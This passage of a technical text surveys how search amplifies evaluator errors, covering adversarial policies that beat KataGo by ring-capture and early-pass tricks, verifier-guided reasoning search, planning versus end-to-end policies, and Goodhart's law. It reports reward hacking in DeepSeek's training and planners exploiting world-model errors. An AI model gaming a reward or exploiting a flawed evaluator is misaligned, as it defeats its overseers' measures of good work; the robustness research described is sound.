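Go programs play better with more search in ordinary games, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that an opponent that looks for the evaluator's mistakes can still win. They considered Lan and colleagues' altered positions unrealistic because the move history makes it look as though KataGo chose a poor move. Their own attacker had to win complete games with legal moves.

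The attacker trained against fixed copies of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. It had the same design as KataGo but started from random weights, and it learned only from its own turns so that it wouldn't simply imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions, which were then allowed to search more.

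When KataGo played without search, the first attacker won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. A hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the new version.

The team then trained a second attacker against the version with the rule. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It works with or without the passing rule. Against the original KataGo, using 600 visits per move itself, it had these results:

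| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search clearly helped KataGo, although 50 games are too few to be sure of the difference between the last two rows. The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

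KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game, and often changed that estimate just one move before losing the ring. This helps explain why extra search had so little effect. The evaluator misjudges positions with such a ring in general, so looking a few moves further usually leads to more positions that it misjudges. The search can correct the error only by reaching the capture itself, and the policy is unlikely to direct it there.

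The weakness extends beyond one program and one sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when they used 100,000 visits per move.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with these rings. The original attacker lost all 50 games against a later version that used only 32 visits per move. But after more training against the new versions, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000.

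In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. The first was a stronger version of KataGo from May 2024, which had trained on ring positions for longer. For the second, they ran nine rounds of training an attacker and then retraining KataGo to resist it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from the way a convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. They then trained a new attacker against each defence.

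| Defence | Attacker's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

All three of these attackers used rings. To a human, the variations look similar and are equally easy to defend against, but KataGo didn't generalize well from one to the next. After the nine rounds, it could beat every earlier attacker with modest search, but not the final one, whose training had used only 26% as much computing as KataGo's. The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may never have to learn to judge these rings.

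More search was an effective defence against some attackers. One attacker won 81% of games against the version from the nine rounds when that version used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Another exploited a flaw unrelated to rings, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for nothing. This attacker won 91% of games against a version from December 2023 at 512 visits, but also did worse when KataGo searched more. A test with one attacker and one amount of search can therefore make a program look much safer or much weaker than it is.

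Training the defenders against known attacks took relatively little computing. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a faster way to find varied attacks might eventually make full protection possible.

### Searching over steps of reasoning

A language model can also search a tree. Each position is an unfinished solution, and each move is the next reasoning step, often a line or a paragraph. The model proposes the steps, and a process reward model or a similar evaluator scores the solution so far.

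Searching over reasoning steps is harder than searching a game tree. A language model can write an almost unlimited number of next steps, whereas a Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves. A finished solution also usually gets only another learned score, rather than a definite result such as a win or loss. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, reported in 2025 that it tried Monte-Carlo tree search while developing its R1 model but could not make it work well.

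The most common method is *beam search*. A program that keeps eight unfinished solutions at a time, for example, writes eight possible next steps for each, scores the 64 results and keeps the best eight. It repeats this until the solutions are complete. Unlike Monte-Carlo search, beam search can't return to a solution it has dropped.

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, which writes complete solutions independently. They used two 7-billion-parameter language models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MATH (competition problems). One of their two evaluators estimated the chance that an unfinished solution would reach the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct. Like Brown and colleagues, they measured coverage, not the accuracy of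 a selected answer.

Beam search was much better when each method produced a single solution. With the step-by-step evaluator on GSM8K, it led by more than 20 percentage points. Repeated sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions and was about 5 points ahead at 32. With the other evaluator on MATH, repeated sampling took the lead at only four solutions and was about 20 points ahead at 32. For DeepSeekMath, the difference depended on how hard the MATH problems were:

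| Beam search's lead in coverage (points) | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance-of-success evaluator, 1 solution | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Chance-of-success evaluator, 32 solutions | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Step-by-step evaluator, 1 solution | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Step-by-step evaluator, 32 solutions | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

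Beam search did worse at 32 solutions even though it generated eight candidate steps for each solution it kept. Yu and colleagues traced most of its failures to the evaluator. In 77–89% of these failures, the search had at least one unfinished solution that could still have led to the right answer but discarded every such solution. Choosing which solutions to keep partly at random, with better odds for higher scores, made the search more likely to keep a usable one.

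However, repeated sampling gives better coverage, meaning that at least one of its solutions is more likely to be correct. Its solutions are generated independently, so they vary more than those kept by a beam search, which often share the same opening steps.

### Does step-by-step search beat best-of-n?

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and its matching process reward model on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8, which uses the reward model to choose among eight independent samples, averaged 72.7% accuracy on final answers, compared with 71.9% for the better of two beam searches and 71.2% for Monte-Carlo search. Neither search was significantly worse than best-of-8, but both generated considerably more text. Coverage, the share of problems for which at least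 one of eight independent samples was correct, was 79.8%, so a better evaluator could have improved the results.

A greedier method always extended the highest-scoring unfinished solution anywhere in the tree and stopped at the first complete one. It did far worse, with an accuracy of 46.0%, probably because the scores of unfinished solutions were too unreliable. The correlation between a solution's score and whether its final answer was correct was about 0.5 near the end but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-n uses only the more reliable scores at the end.

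Small risks also add up over a long solution. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analysed a search that keeps only one unfinished solution. If it has a 2% chance of making an unrecoverable choice at each step, it gets through 30 steps safely only 55% of the time. Considering more candidates per step adds good options, but also bad ones that might score too highly. When few of the candidates are good, adding more can make an unrecoverable choice more likely. Keeping several unfinished solutions helps, because the search then loses all the good candidates only if several bad ones outscore them at the same step.

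That protection is weaker if the solutions are nearly identical, because the evaluator will probably misjudge them in the same way. Joo and Klabjan therefore subtract a penalty for similarity. Suppose the search can keep two of three solutions, which score 0.90, 0.89 and 0.80, and the first two are almost the same. With a penalty weight of 0.3, the similar pair gets 1.79 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.19. The first and third, if they have nothing in common, get 1.70 − 0.3 × √2 = 1.28, so the search keeps that pair.

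| Accuracy on 500 MATH problems | Best-of-n | Beam search | Beam search with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 solutions | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 solutions | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 16 solutions | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 64 solutions | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

*Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results for tree search. It compares methods that each aimed for 16 complete solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and logic. With Llama-3.1-8B and a specialized process reward model, best-of-n averaged 54.3%. Beam search reached 56.9% and generated 31% less text. Monte-Carlo search reached 56.1% but generated more than four times as much text as best-of-n, often concentrating its search on the first few steps and then finishing the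 solution in one go.

Their own method limits how many unfinished solutions the search keeps at each depth. Once a depth is full, the search can only extend solutions at that depth or deeper, so it can't use all its compute on the opening steps. It can still return to an alternative when a solution starts to look bad. This method averaged 62.4% and generated 41% more text than best-of-n.

The limit itself may account for only part of the gain. In a test with Qwen3-14B, best-of-n averaged 38.8%, beam search 40.7% and the basic version of the new method 41.7%. Accuracy rose to 44.9% when the search also discarded unfinished solutions that began like one it had already completed. Discarding them makes room for different approaches, so variety seems to have helped here, as it did for Joo and Klabjan. Stopping early once several finished solutions agreed raised accuracy to 45.7% and reduced the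 amount of text generated. The text counts cover only the model that writes the solutions, not the evaluator, which runs many more times when it scores every step than when it scores only finished answers.

None of these studies used a language model with more than 14 billion parameters, and their evaluators and problems differ, so they don't establish how much tree search would help a stronger model. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, identifies the amount of computation required and the quality of the evaluator as the two main obstacles. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the evaluator mattered more than the choice of search method. When they replaced the specialized reward model with Llama's own judgement of each step, every method's score fell by 14 to 17 percentage points. With the specialized reward model, the best and worst search methods differed by only 8 points.

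## Deciding between planning at run time and a policy trained end to end

If the evaluator matters more than the choice of search method, a designer may wonder whether to search at all. An end-to-end policy outputs an action in one pass through a network, so there is no planner to exploit an evaluator's errors at run time. The better choice depends on the time available for each decision, the data, whether the goal will change after training, the quality of the world model, and how easily engineers can trace faults.

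### What each side offers

A policy takes about the same short time for every decision, while a planner's time depends on how much it searches. Suppose a robot has to act every 100 milliseconds, its plans are ten steps long, and its world model takes 2 milliseconds to predict one step for a whole batch of plans. Each step depends on the one before, so a round of CEM takes 20 milliseconds and the planner has time for at most five rounds.

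A policy that imitates people needs examples of good actions, including recoveries from its own mistakes. A world model can also learn from clumsy or random actions, because it only has to predict their results. An evaluator can learn from the judgments of people who can't do the task themselves. But a planner may need both a world model and an evaluator, and both have to be accurate in the situations the search reaches.

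Planners are usually easier to redirect. If a town bans delivery robots from the street outside a school between 3 and 4 pm, an operator can raise the penalty for that street in the planner's cost map during that hour. A policy needs more training unless its designers gave it an input for such rules. Many robot policies take a goal as input, such as a picture of the finished task, and can switch between goals of the kind they trained on.

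A planner with an exact world model, as in chess, can find good actions that no training example contained, but a planner with a poor model can do worse than a policy that doesn't predict outcomes at all. Engineers can inspect much more when a planner fails than when a policy does. They can look up the planner's candidate actions, predictions and scores, then replace one part and rerun the case.

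### Chess without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a chess program could play without looking ahead. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict the labels. To choose a move, the program uses the network to score every legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

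It reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. The team also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same kind, with and without search:

| Program | Policy alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
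| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | – | – | 2711 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | – | 2299 | – |

Searching with 400 visits per move added 478 Elo points to AlphaZero's best result without search and 440 to Leela's. A player with a 440-point lead can expect to score about 93%, so search still made both systems much stronger.

The new network also had trouble finishing won games. It gave a forced mate in three moves the same top score as a mate in five, so it could keep switching plans without ever delivering mate. The team used Stockfish's move when both the network and Stockfish scored all of the network's top five moves above 99%, so the program got some help from search.

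Strictly speaking, the network is an evaluator with a one-move search. A small version trained to predict Stockfish's move solved 65.7% of test puzzles, while one trained to score moves solved 83.3%. Most of that difference probably came from the amount of training data, because scoring every move gives about 29 labels per position instead of one.

### Driving on nuPlan

nuPlan is a driving simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on 1,118 of its scenarios, each 15 seconds long. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, progress and comfort. The other cars either replay their recorded movements or react to the test car.

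The team's own planner, PDM-Closed, has no learned parts. It follows the centre of a lane and makes 15 proposals by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It assumes other road users keep a constant velocity, simulates each proposal for four seconds, and picks the best with a hand-written score. If the best proposal would still lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes.

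With reacting traffic, PDM-Closed scored 92 and the best learned planner, PlanCNN, scored 72. A simple car-following rule more than twenty years old also beat PlanCNN, scoring 77. PDM-Closed took 91 milliseconds per decision, compared with 43 for PlanCNN.

Imitating human drivers well did not ensure good driving. PDM-Open, a small network, was the best at predicting the human driver's path, scoring 86 on that measure against 42 for PDM-Closed, but it scored only 54 when it had to drive. In one example, its small errors built up until the car left the road.

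These results support planning more than they support learned evaluators, because PDM-Closed's hand-written score closely resembles the benchmark's own. The simulator also gave every planner a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users. Learned planners have since caught up, according to figures in Look (2026), *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, and Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), *Mosaic*, but combinations now score highest:

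| Planner | Type | Replayed traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| CaRL | Learned | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | – | 93.8 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Combined | 94.3 | 92.9 |
| Mosaic | Combined | 95.6 | 94.2 |

GIGAFLOW learned entirely by driving among copies of itself in simulation and used no nuPlan data. Hand-written planners have improved too, and *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes one that clearly outperforms PDM-Closed. But the simple reactive cars in the nuPlan benchmark may favour such planners. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced these cars with more realistic traffic, the scores of rule-based and combined planners fell.

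A crude world model worked almost as well as perfect predictions on this benchmark. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports that PDM-Closed scored 92.8 in replayed traffic with its constant-velocity predictions, 93.8 with perfect predictions and 41.1 with none. When Dauner and colleagues removed forecasting, the score fell only from 92 to 86 in reacting traffic, so the two tests probably didn't remove the same thing. Perfect predictions helped more on interPlan, which tests rarer and more interactive situations, raising the score from 42.5 to 47.0.

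UniAD is an end-to-end driving model whose learned planner uses the output of its learned perception. To trace its faults, Look kept the perception fixed and tried 16 hand-written planners in 436 photorealistic scenarios. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8, but seven did worse than UniAD's own planner. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best hand-written planner completed the route with the same perception, so UniAD's planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so swapping planners didn't show whether perception or planning caused the collision.

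### Why DeepSeek dropped tree search

DeepSeek tried process reward models and Monte-Carlo tree search early in its work on R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek gave up process reward models because it's hard to define a single step in general reasoning or judge whether it is correct. Training against a learned judge of steps also led to *reward hacking* (exploitation during training), and the judge needed retraining. Tree search struggled partly because there were too many possible continuations. It also needed a precise evaluator of unfinished answers, which was hard to train, so the model couldn't keep improving through its own searches.

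Reinforcement learning worked well because DeepSeek could check many answers by rule. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company compared mathematics answers with known solutions and ran code against tests. The first version, R1-Zero, wrote 16 answers to each question, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also learned to check its work and try other approaches within a single answer, so the policy itself did some of the searching that a planner would otherwise do.

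DeepSeek still used learned reward models where it had no rule for checking answers. It limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Extra computation at run time still helped, and a majority vote raised R1-Zero's AIME accuracy to 86.7%. *DeepSearch* (2025) later put tree search back into the training of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters.

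### One model that can act or plan

Comparing separate systems leaves many differences uncontrolled. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by training one model, with 17 million parameters, that can either act directly or plan. Given a picture of the goal, the model can output a short run of actions directly. It can also propose many longer plans, predict where each one leads, improve them with five steps of gradient descent and pick the one that should end closest to the goal.

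| Simulated task | Acting directly | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 85.3% | 98.7% |
| Move a cube | 100% | 100% |
| Handle a drawer, window and buttons | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| Solve a button puzzle | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| Average | 86.7% | 91.5% |

Each method had 150 trials per task, and only the gain on the T-shaped block is clearly larger than chance would explain. Each plan took about 19 milliseconds, compared with about 655 for LeWorldModel with CEM. On the block task, using more than eight candidates or five improvement steps did not consistently improve results.

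Planning was unreliable on long tasks. With goals 100 steps away, it succeeded in 46.2% of trials on average and in only 3.3% on the puzzle. The team also tested the model on a real robot arm, but only acting directly, without planning, so the evidence for planning comes from simulation.

### Using search to train a policy

A designer can also use search during training and leave it out at run time. In AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo, the policy learns to imitate the search, and after enough rounds of training it is strong by itself. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using only its policy.

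The resulting policy is fast, but it keeps the objective and mistakes of the search that trained it. Correcting the evaluator later doesn't help until engineers retrain the policy, as with reinforcement learning from a reward model. Training the evaluator and policy together also makes them more likely to make mistakes in the same situations, as KataGo's did with large rings of stones.

### Using a policy to propose plans

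In the opposite arrangement, the policy supplies candidates and a planner chooses among them. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the policy's candidates can matter, using an NVIDIA model, also called LeWAM, trained on about 200 human demonstrations per task. Planners that searched over raw actions instead succeeded in only 3–8% of trials, which the team attributes to the planners exploiting the world model's errors.

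The policy in this model turns random numbers into actions. When the planner searched over those random numbers instead of searching over actions directly, every candidate was an action the policy might take. The success rate rose from 94.0% to 97.6% on lifting a block and from 80.4% to 87.2% on fitting a nut over a peg, but fell from 82.8% to 78.8% on moving a can. However, the planner can hardly find anything the policy wouldn't propose. For example, if the demonstrators always reached around an obstacle on the left, the planner will rarely try reaching around it on the right.

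Mosaic reduces this problem by taking proposals from two planners, PDM-Closed and the mostly learned FlowDrive*. It uses a hand-written check to reject plans that would cause a collision and a hand-written score to select from the rest. If both plans fail the check, the car brakes. Mosaic had 16 at-fault collisions in nuPlan's 1,118 scenarios, compared with 25 for each planner alone and 40 for Mosaic without the check. Le Large and colleagues traced all 16 and found that none came from the choice between planners. Running both planners took 2.0 seconds of computing per scenario, compared with 1.7 for FlowDrive* alone.

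Mosaic's parts were not trained together, so engineers can replace either planner. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) similarly keeps LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor fixed while changing the planner and adding a component that reads the final state from the features. Average success on four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%.

Fu and colleagues' joint training gives up some of this freedom. The policy and the world model share an encoder, so retraining it for one changes the other, and a fault in the encoder can harm both the policy's proposals and the model's predictions. Joint training may also make the world model worse. When Fu and colleagues removed the policy and planned with CEM, their model succeeded in 84.0% of trials on the block task, compared with 92.4% for LeWorldModel, which was trained only to predict. On the cube task, however, their model did better,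 with 86.0% against 63.8%. Joint training also helped the policy, which averaged 86.7% when acting directly, compared with 79.0% with a fixed, pretrained encoder.

### Four designs compared

| | Cost map | MPC | Best-of-n | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per decision | One grid search per route | Tens to thousands of predicted plans | n answers, plus scoring | Dozens to millions of scored positions |
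| Data | Example routes or recorded drives | Recorded actions; rewards or comparisons if the score is learned | Thousands of comparisons or more | Self-play games or labelled steps |
| Changing the goal | Enter a new destination; edit or relearn prices for new preferences | Change the goal or cost; retrain any learned terminal value | Replace the reward model | Retrain the evaluator and usually the policy |
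| World model | An up-to-date map | Essential, and errors can build up over a plan | Not needed | Exact rules in games; not needed for text |
| Tracing a fault | Read the prices along the route | Compare predicted and actual results | Check whether the samples included a better answer | Check whether the search tried the better move and how it scored |
| When to prefer a policy | The vehicle must react at once to something nearby | Time is short, or the world model is poor and good demonstrations are plentiful | Rules can check answers in training, or use is heavy | Moves must be instant, or unfinished work is hard to score |

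## Why stronger search finds the evaluator's errors

In all four designs, a stronger search is more likely to find an option that the evaluator overrates, like the rare wrong answer in the best-of-n example. Whether the extra search does more harm than good depends on how large the errors can be and which options they affect.

### The optimizer's curse

Not every error makes more search harmful. Suppose each option's true quality and the evaluator's error on it are independent random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the option's score is their sum.

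| Options | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of the winner's score. If the errors had twice the spread, their variance would be four times as large, and quality would contribute only a fifth of the score.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to favor options whose estimates are too high. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. Their 2007 correction to that paper gives figures for a choice among three options when the errors have a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the estimate for the chosen one is on average 0.85 too high. If their true values are one unit apart, the overestimate falls to 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At three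 units apart, the overestimate is 0.07, and the best option is chosen 98% of the time. The curse is therefore strongest when the options are nearly equal and a wrong choice does little harm. It also grows with the number of options. For 30 equal options, the overestimate is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The winner is still the right choice. As Gelman (2026) explains in *The optimizer's curse*, the curse makes the winner's estimate too optimistic but doesn't make the decision bad. In the table, the winner's true quality more than doubles between 10 and 1,000 options, though the gains slow down. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard limit of √(2 ln N) for the expected maximum of N draws from this bell curve, so even a million options can't raise the winner's expected quality above 3.72.

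Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with the value expected beforehand. In this example, this halves every score, which corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking. The adjustment can change the choice when the evaluator is less reliable about some options than others. Suppose an unfamiliar option scores 4, with an error whose standard deviation is 2, and a familiar option scores 2, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5. After the adjustment, the unfamiliar option has an expected quality of 0.8 and the familiar one 1.6, so a planner that compares the raw scores picks the worse option.

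### When more search makes the choice worse

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give an exact condition for best-of-n. Rank all the options by score, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at rank u, where 0 is the bottom and 1 is the top. The expected quality of the chosen option is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du

As n grows, the weight n u^(n−1) shifts towards the top ranks. If Q never falls, meaning that higher-scoring options are at least as good on average, increasing n never lowers V. This is the case when errors are independent of quality and follow a bell curve. If Q rises to a peak and then falls, V also has a single peak, which may be at n = 1.

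Bakshi and Bose prove a similar result for MPPI. Lowering the temperature raises the expected true return of a plan sampled according to the planner's weights, as long as scores and true returns are positively correlated under those weights. Lowering it further starts to reduce that return when the evaluator no longer correctly ranks the plans that currently have the most weight, even if it ranks the other plans well.

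### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−cx) for every positive c. Human heights have a thin tail and personal fortunes have a heavy one. If two people have an extreme combined height, both are probably tall, but if they have an extreme combined fortune, probably one is very rich and the other has ordinary wealth.

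Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply this to a score that is the sum of true quality and error. They consider all the options that score above some threshold. As the threshold rises, the average quality of these options returns to the average for all options, so an extreme search does no better than a random pick. Their proof requires three conditions:

- The error is independent of true quality.
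- The error's tail is heavy in a slightly stricter sense than the one above. When the sum of two errors is very large, nearly all of it comes from one of them.
- True quality has a finite average, and its tail is thinner than the error's by a factor that grows faster than the threshold.

The opposite happens if the error is independent but its tail is thinner than any exponential curve. Average true quality then keeps growing as the threshold rises, provided true quality has no upper limit.

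Limiting the KL divergence from the original policy doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the original policy's chance of scoring above x is 1/x³, for x of 1 or more. A new policy that scores above 1,000 in 1% of cases raises the average score by about 15 while staying only 0.15 nats from the original. One that scores above a million once in 100,000 cases achieves the same gain at 0.0003 nats. If true quality has a thin tail, its average can hardly change over such a small distance, so nearly all of the gain is error. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them.

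How much search causes harm depends on how heavy the tail of the evaluator's error distribution is. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 512 options and errors from Student's t distribution, whose tail gets thinner as its parameter ν increases. When ν was between 2.5 and 6, true quality peaked and then declined. When ν was 30, quality was still rising at 512 options, although in theory it must eventually fall. A test with a limited number of options therefore can't rule out a decline with more.

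Reward model scores seem to have thin tails. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that one reward model, Starling 7B, gave to 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model and found that they roughly followed a bell curve. However, in experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality rose and then fell, which can't happen if the reward model's errors are thin-tailed and independent of the answer's quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably do depend on quality.

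### Errors that depend on quality

Suppose half of a language model's answers to a question are right. The right answers' scores follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The wrong answers' scores have a lower mean, 0, but vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Score | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48% |
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 12% |
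| 6 | 2% |

Answer quality tends to rise with the evaluator's score up to about 1.8 and fall beyond that. Only about one answer in 390 scores above 4, so a small search rarely finds such an overrated answer.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the means matter most when n is small and the spreads matter most when n is large. If the wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy eventually falls to zero, no matter how low their average score is. Yano and colleagues estimate that the two sides draw level at about

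n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. In the example, n* is about 7. The formula is only a rough guide at such small numbers. One right answer in 44 scores above 3, and so does one wrong answer in 44, so the top scores really draw level at about 88 answers. The estimate is very sensitive to the difference in spread. Reducing the wrong answers' standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.25 raises n* to about 3,000.

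The same problem can occur when quality is a matter of degree. Gui and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's errors follow a bell curve and vary most at one level of quality, an unlimited search ends up choosing options of that quality. If the worst options have the most variable scores, the search does worse than picking at random. In one simulation where this happened, the evaluator still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

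Errors can also be larger on average for worse options. A reward model might, for example, overrate long, confident answers that contain more mistakes. If quality and error follow bell curves, the average change in quality for each extra point of score is

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of quality, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that search still improves quality when quality varies more than the error does. If the error varies more, search can be harmful from the start. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score costs a quarter of a point of quality.

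They also give an example in which the error has a heavy tail and depends on quality. The 1% of options with the largest errors have, on average, only a hundredth of the overall mean quality, and more search drives the quality of the selected option towards zero, the minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already distinguished this kind of harmful optimization from optimization that merely stops being useful.

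Such failures may be uncommon in practice at moderate amounts of search. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, the answers in the top eighth of scores were right less often than average. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked with two answers to choose from and was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. With three others, taking a single random answer gave the highest accuracy.

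### Goodhart's law and unfamiliar options

*Goodhart's law* says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide the ways this can happen into four types:

| Type | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error | The best-scored of 1,000 options is only half as good as its score |
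| Extremal | The search reaches options where the score no longer tracks the goal | A robot takes a marsh for a lawn |
| Causal | An action changes the score without the expected effect on the goal | A robotic hand only appears to grasp a ball |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals exploits the measure | A Go program learns to beat KataGo by building rings |

A planner is especially prone to extremal failures because it can choose options unlike any in the evaluator's training data. Sometimes the evaluator has learned a relationship that is too simple. Suppose a delivery at speed v has a true quality of v − v²/10, because driving faster saves time but damages more of the load. The training runs were all at 1 m/s or slower, and the evaluator learned to use v as the score, which is off by at most 0.1 on those runs. A planner that maximizes this score always chooses the fastest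 speed it considers. If the limit is 5 m/s, that is the best speed. If the limit is 10 m/s, the true quality is zero, and if it is 15 m/s, the true quality is −7.5 although the score is 15.

In other cases, the relationship itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. More data from calmer days wouldn't reveal the problem.

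*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failures to interpolation and extremal failures to extrapolation, and warns that extremal failures can appear suddenly. Drawing more candidates makes extremal failures more likely because it includes rarer options. CEM and gradient descent can go further, because each round starts from the results of the last and can move well away from the original proposals.

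### A limit that depends only on the spread of the errors

Engineers rarely know how an evaluator's errors are distributed or how they depend on a proposal's quality. Bakshi and Bose derive a limit on the harm these errors can cause that requires knowing only their spread over the planner's own proposals.

Suppose there are N plans, each with an initial weight of 1/N. After scoring, plan i has weight pᵢ, which is wᵢ = Npᵢ times its initial weight. Let eᵢ be the plan's score minus its true return. The *estimated gain* is the weighted average score minus the plain average score, and the *true gain* is the same difference in true returns. Subtracting one from the other gives

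estimated gain − true gain = (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1)eᵢ = (1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1)(eᵢ − ē)

where ē is the average error. Subtracting ē makes no difference because the values of wᵢ − 1 add up to zero, which is also why an error shared by all the plans does no harm. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. Therefore

|estimated gain − true gain| ≤ σₑ√χ²

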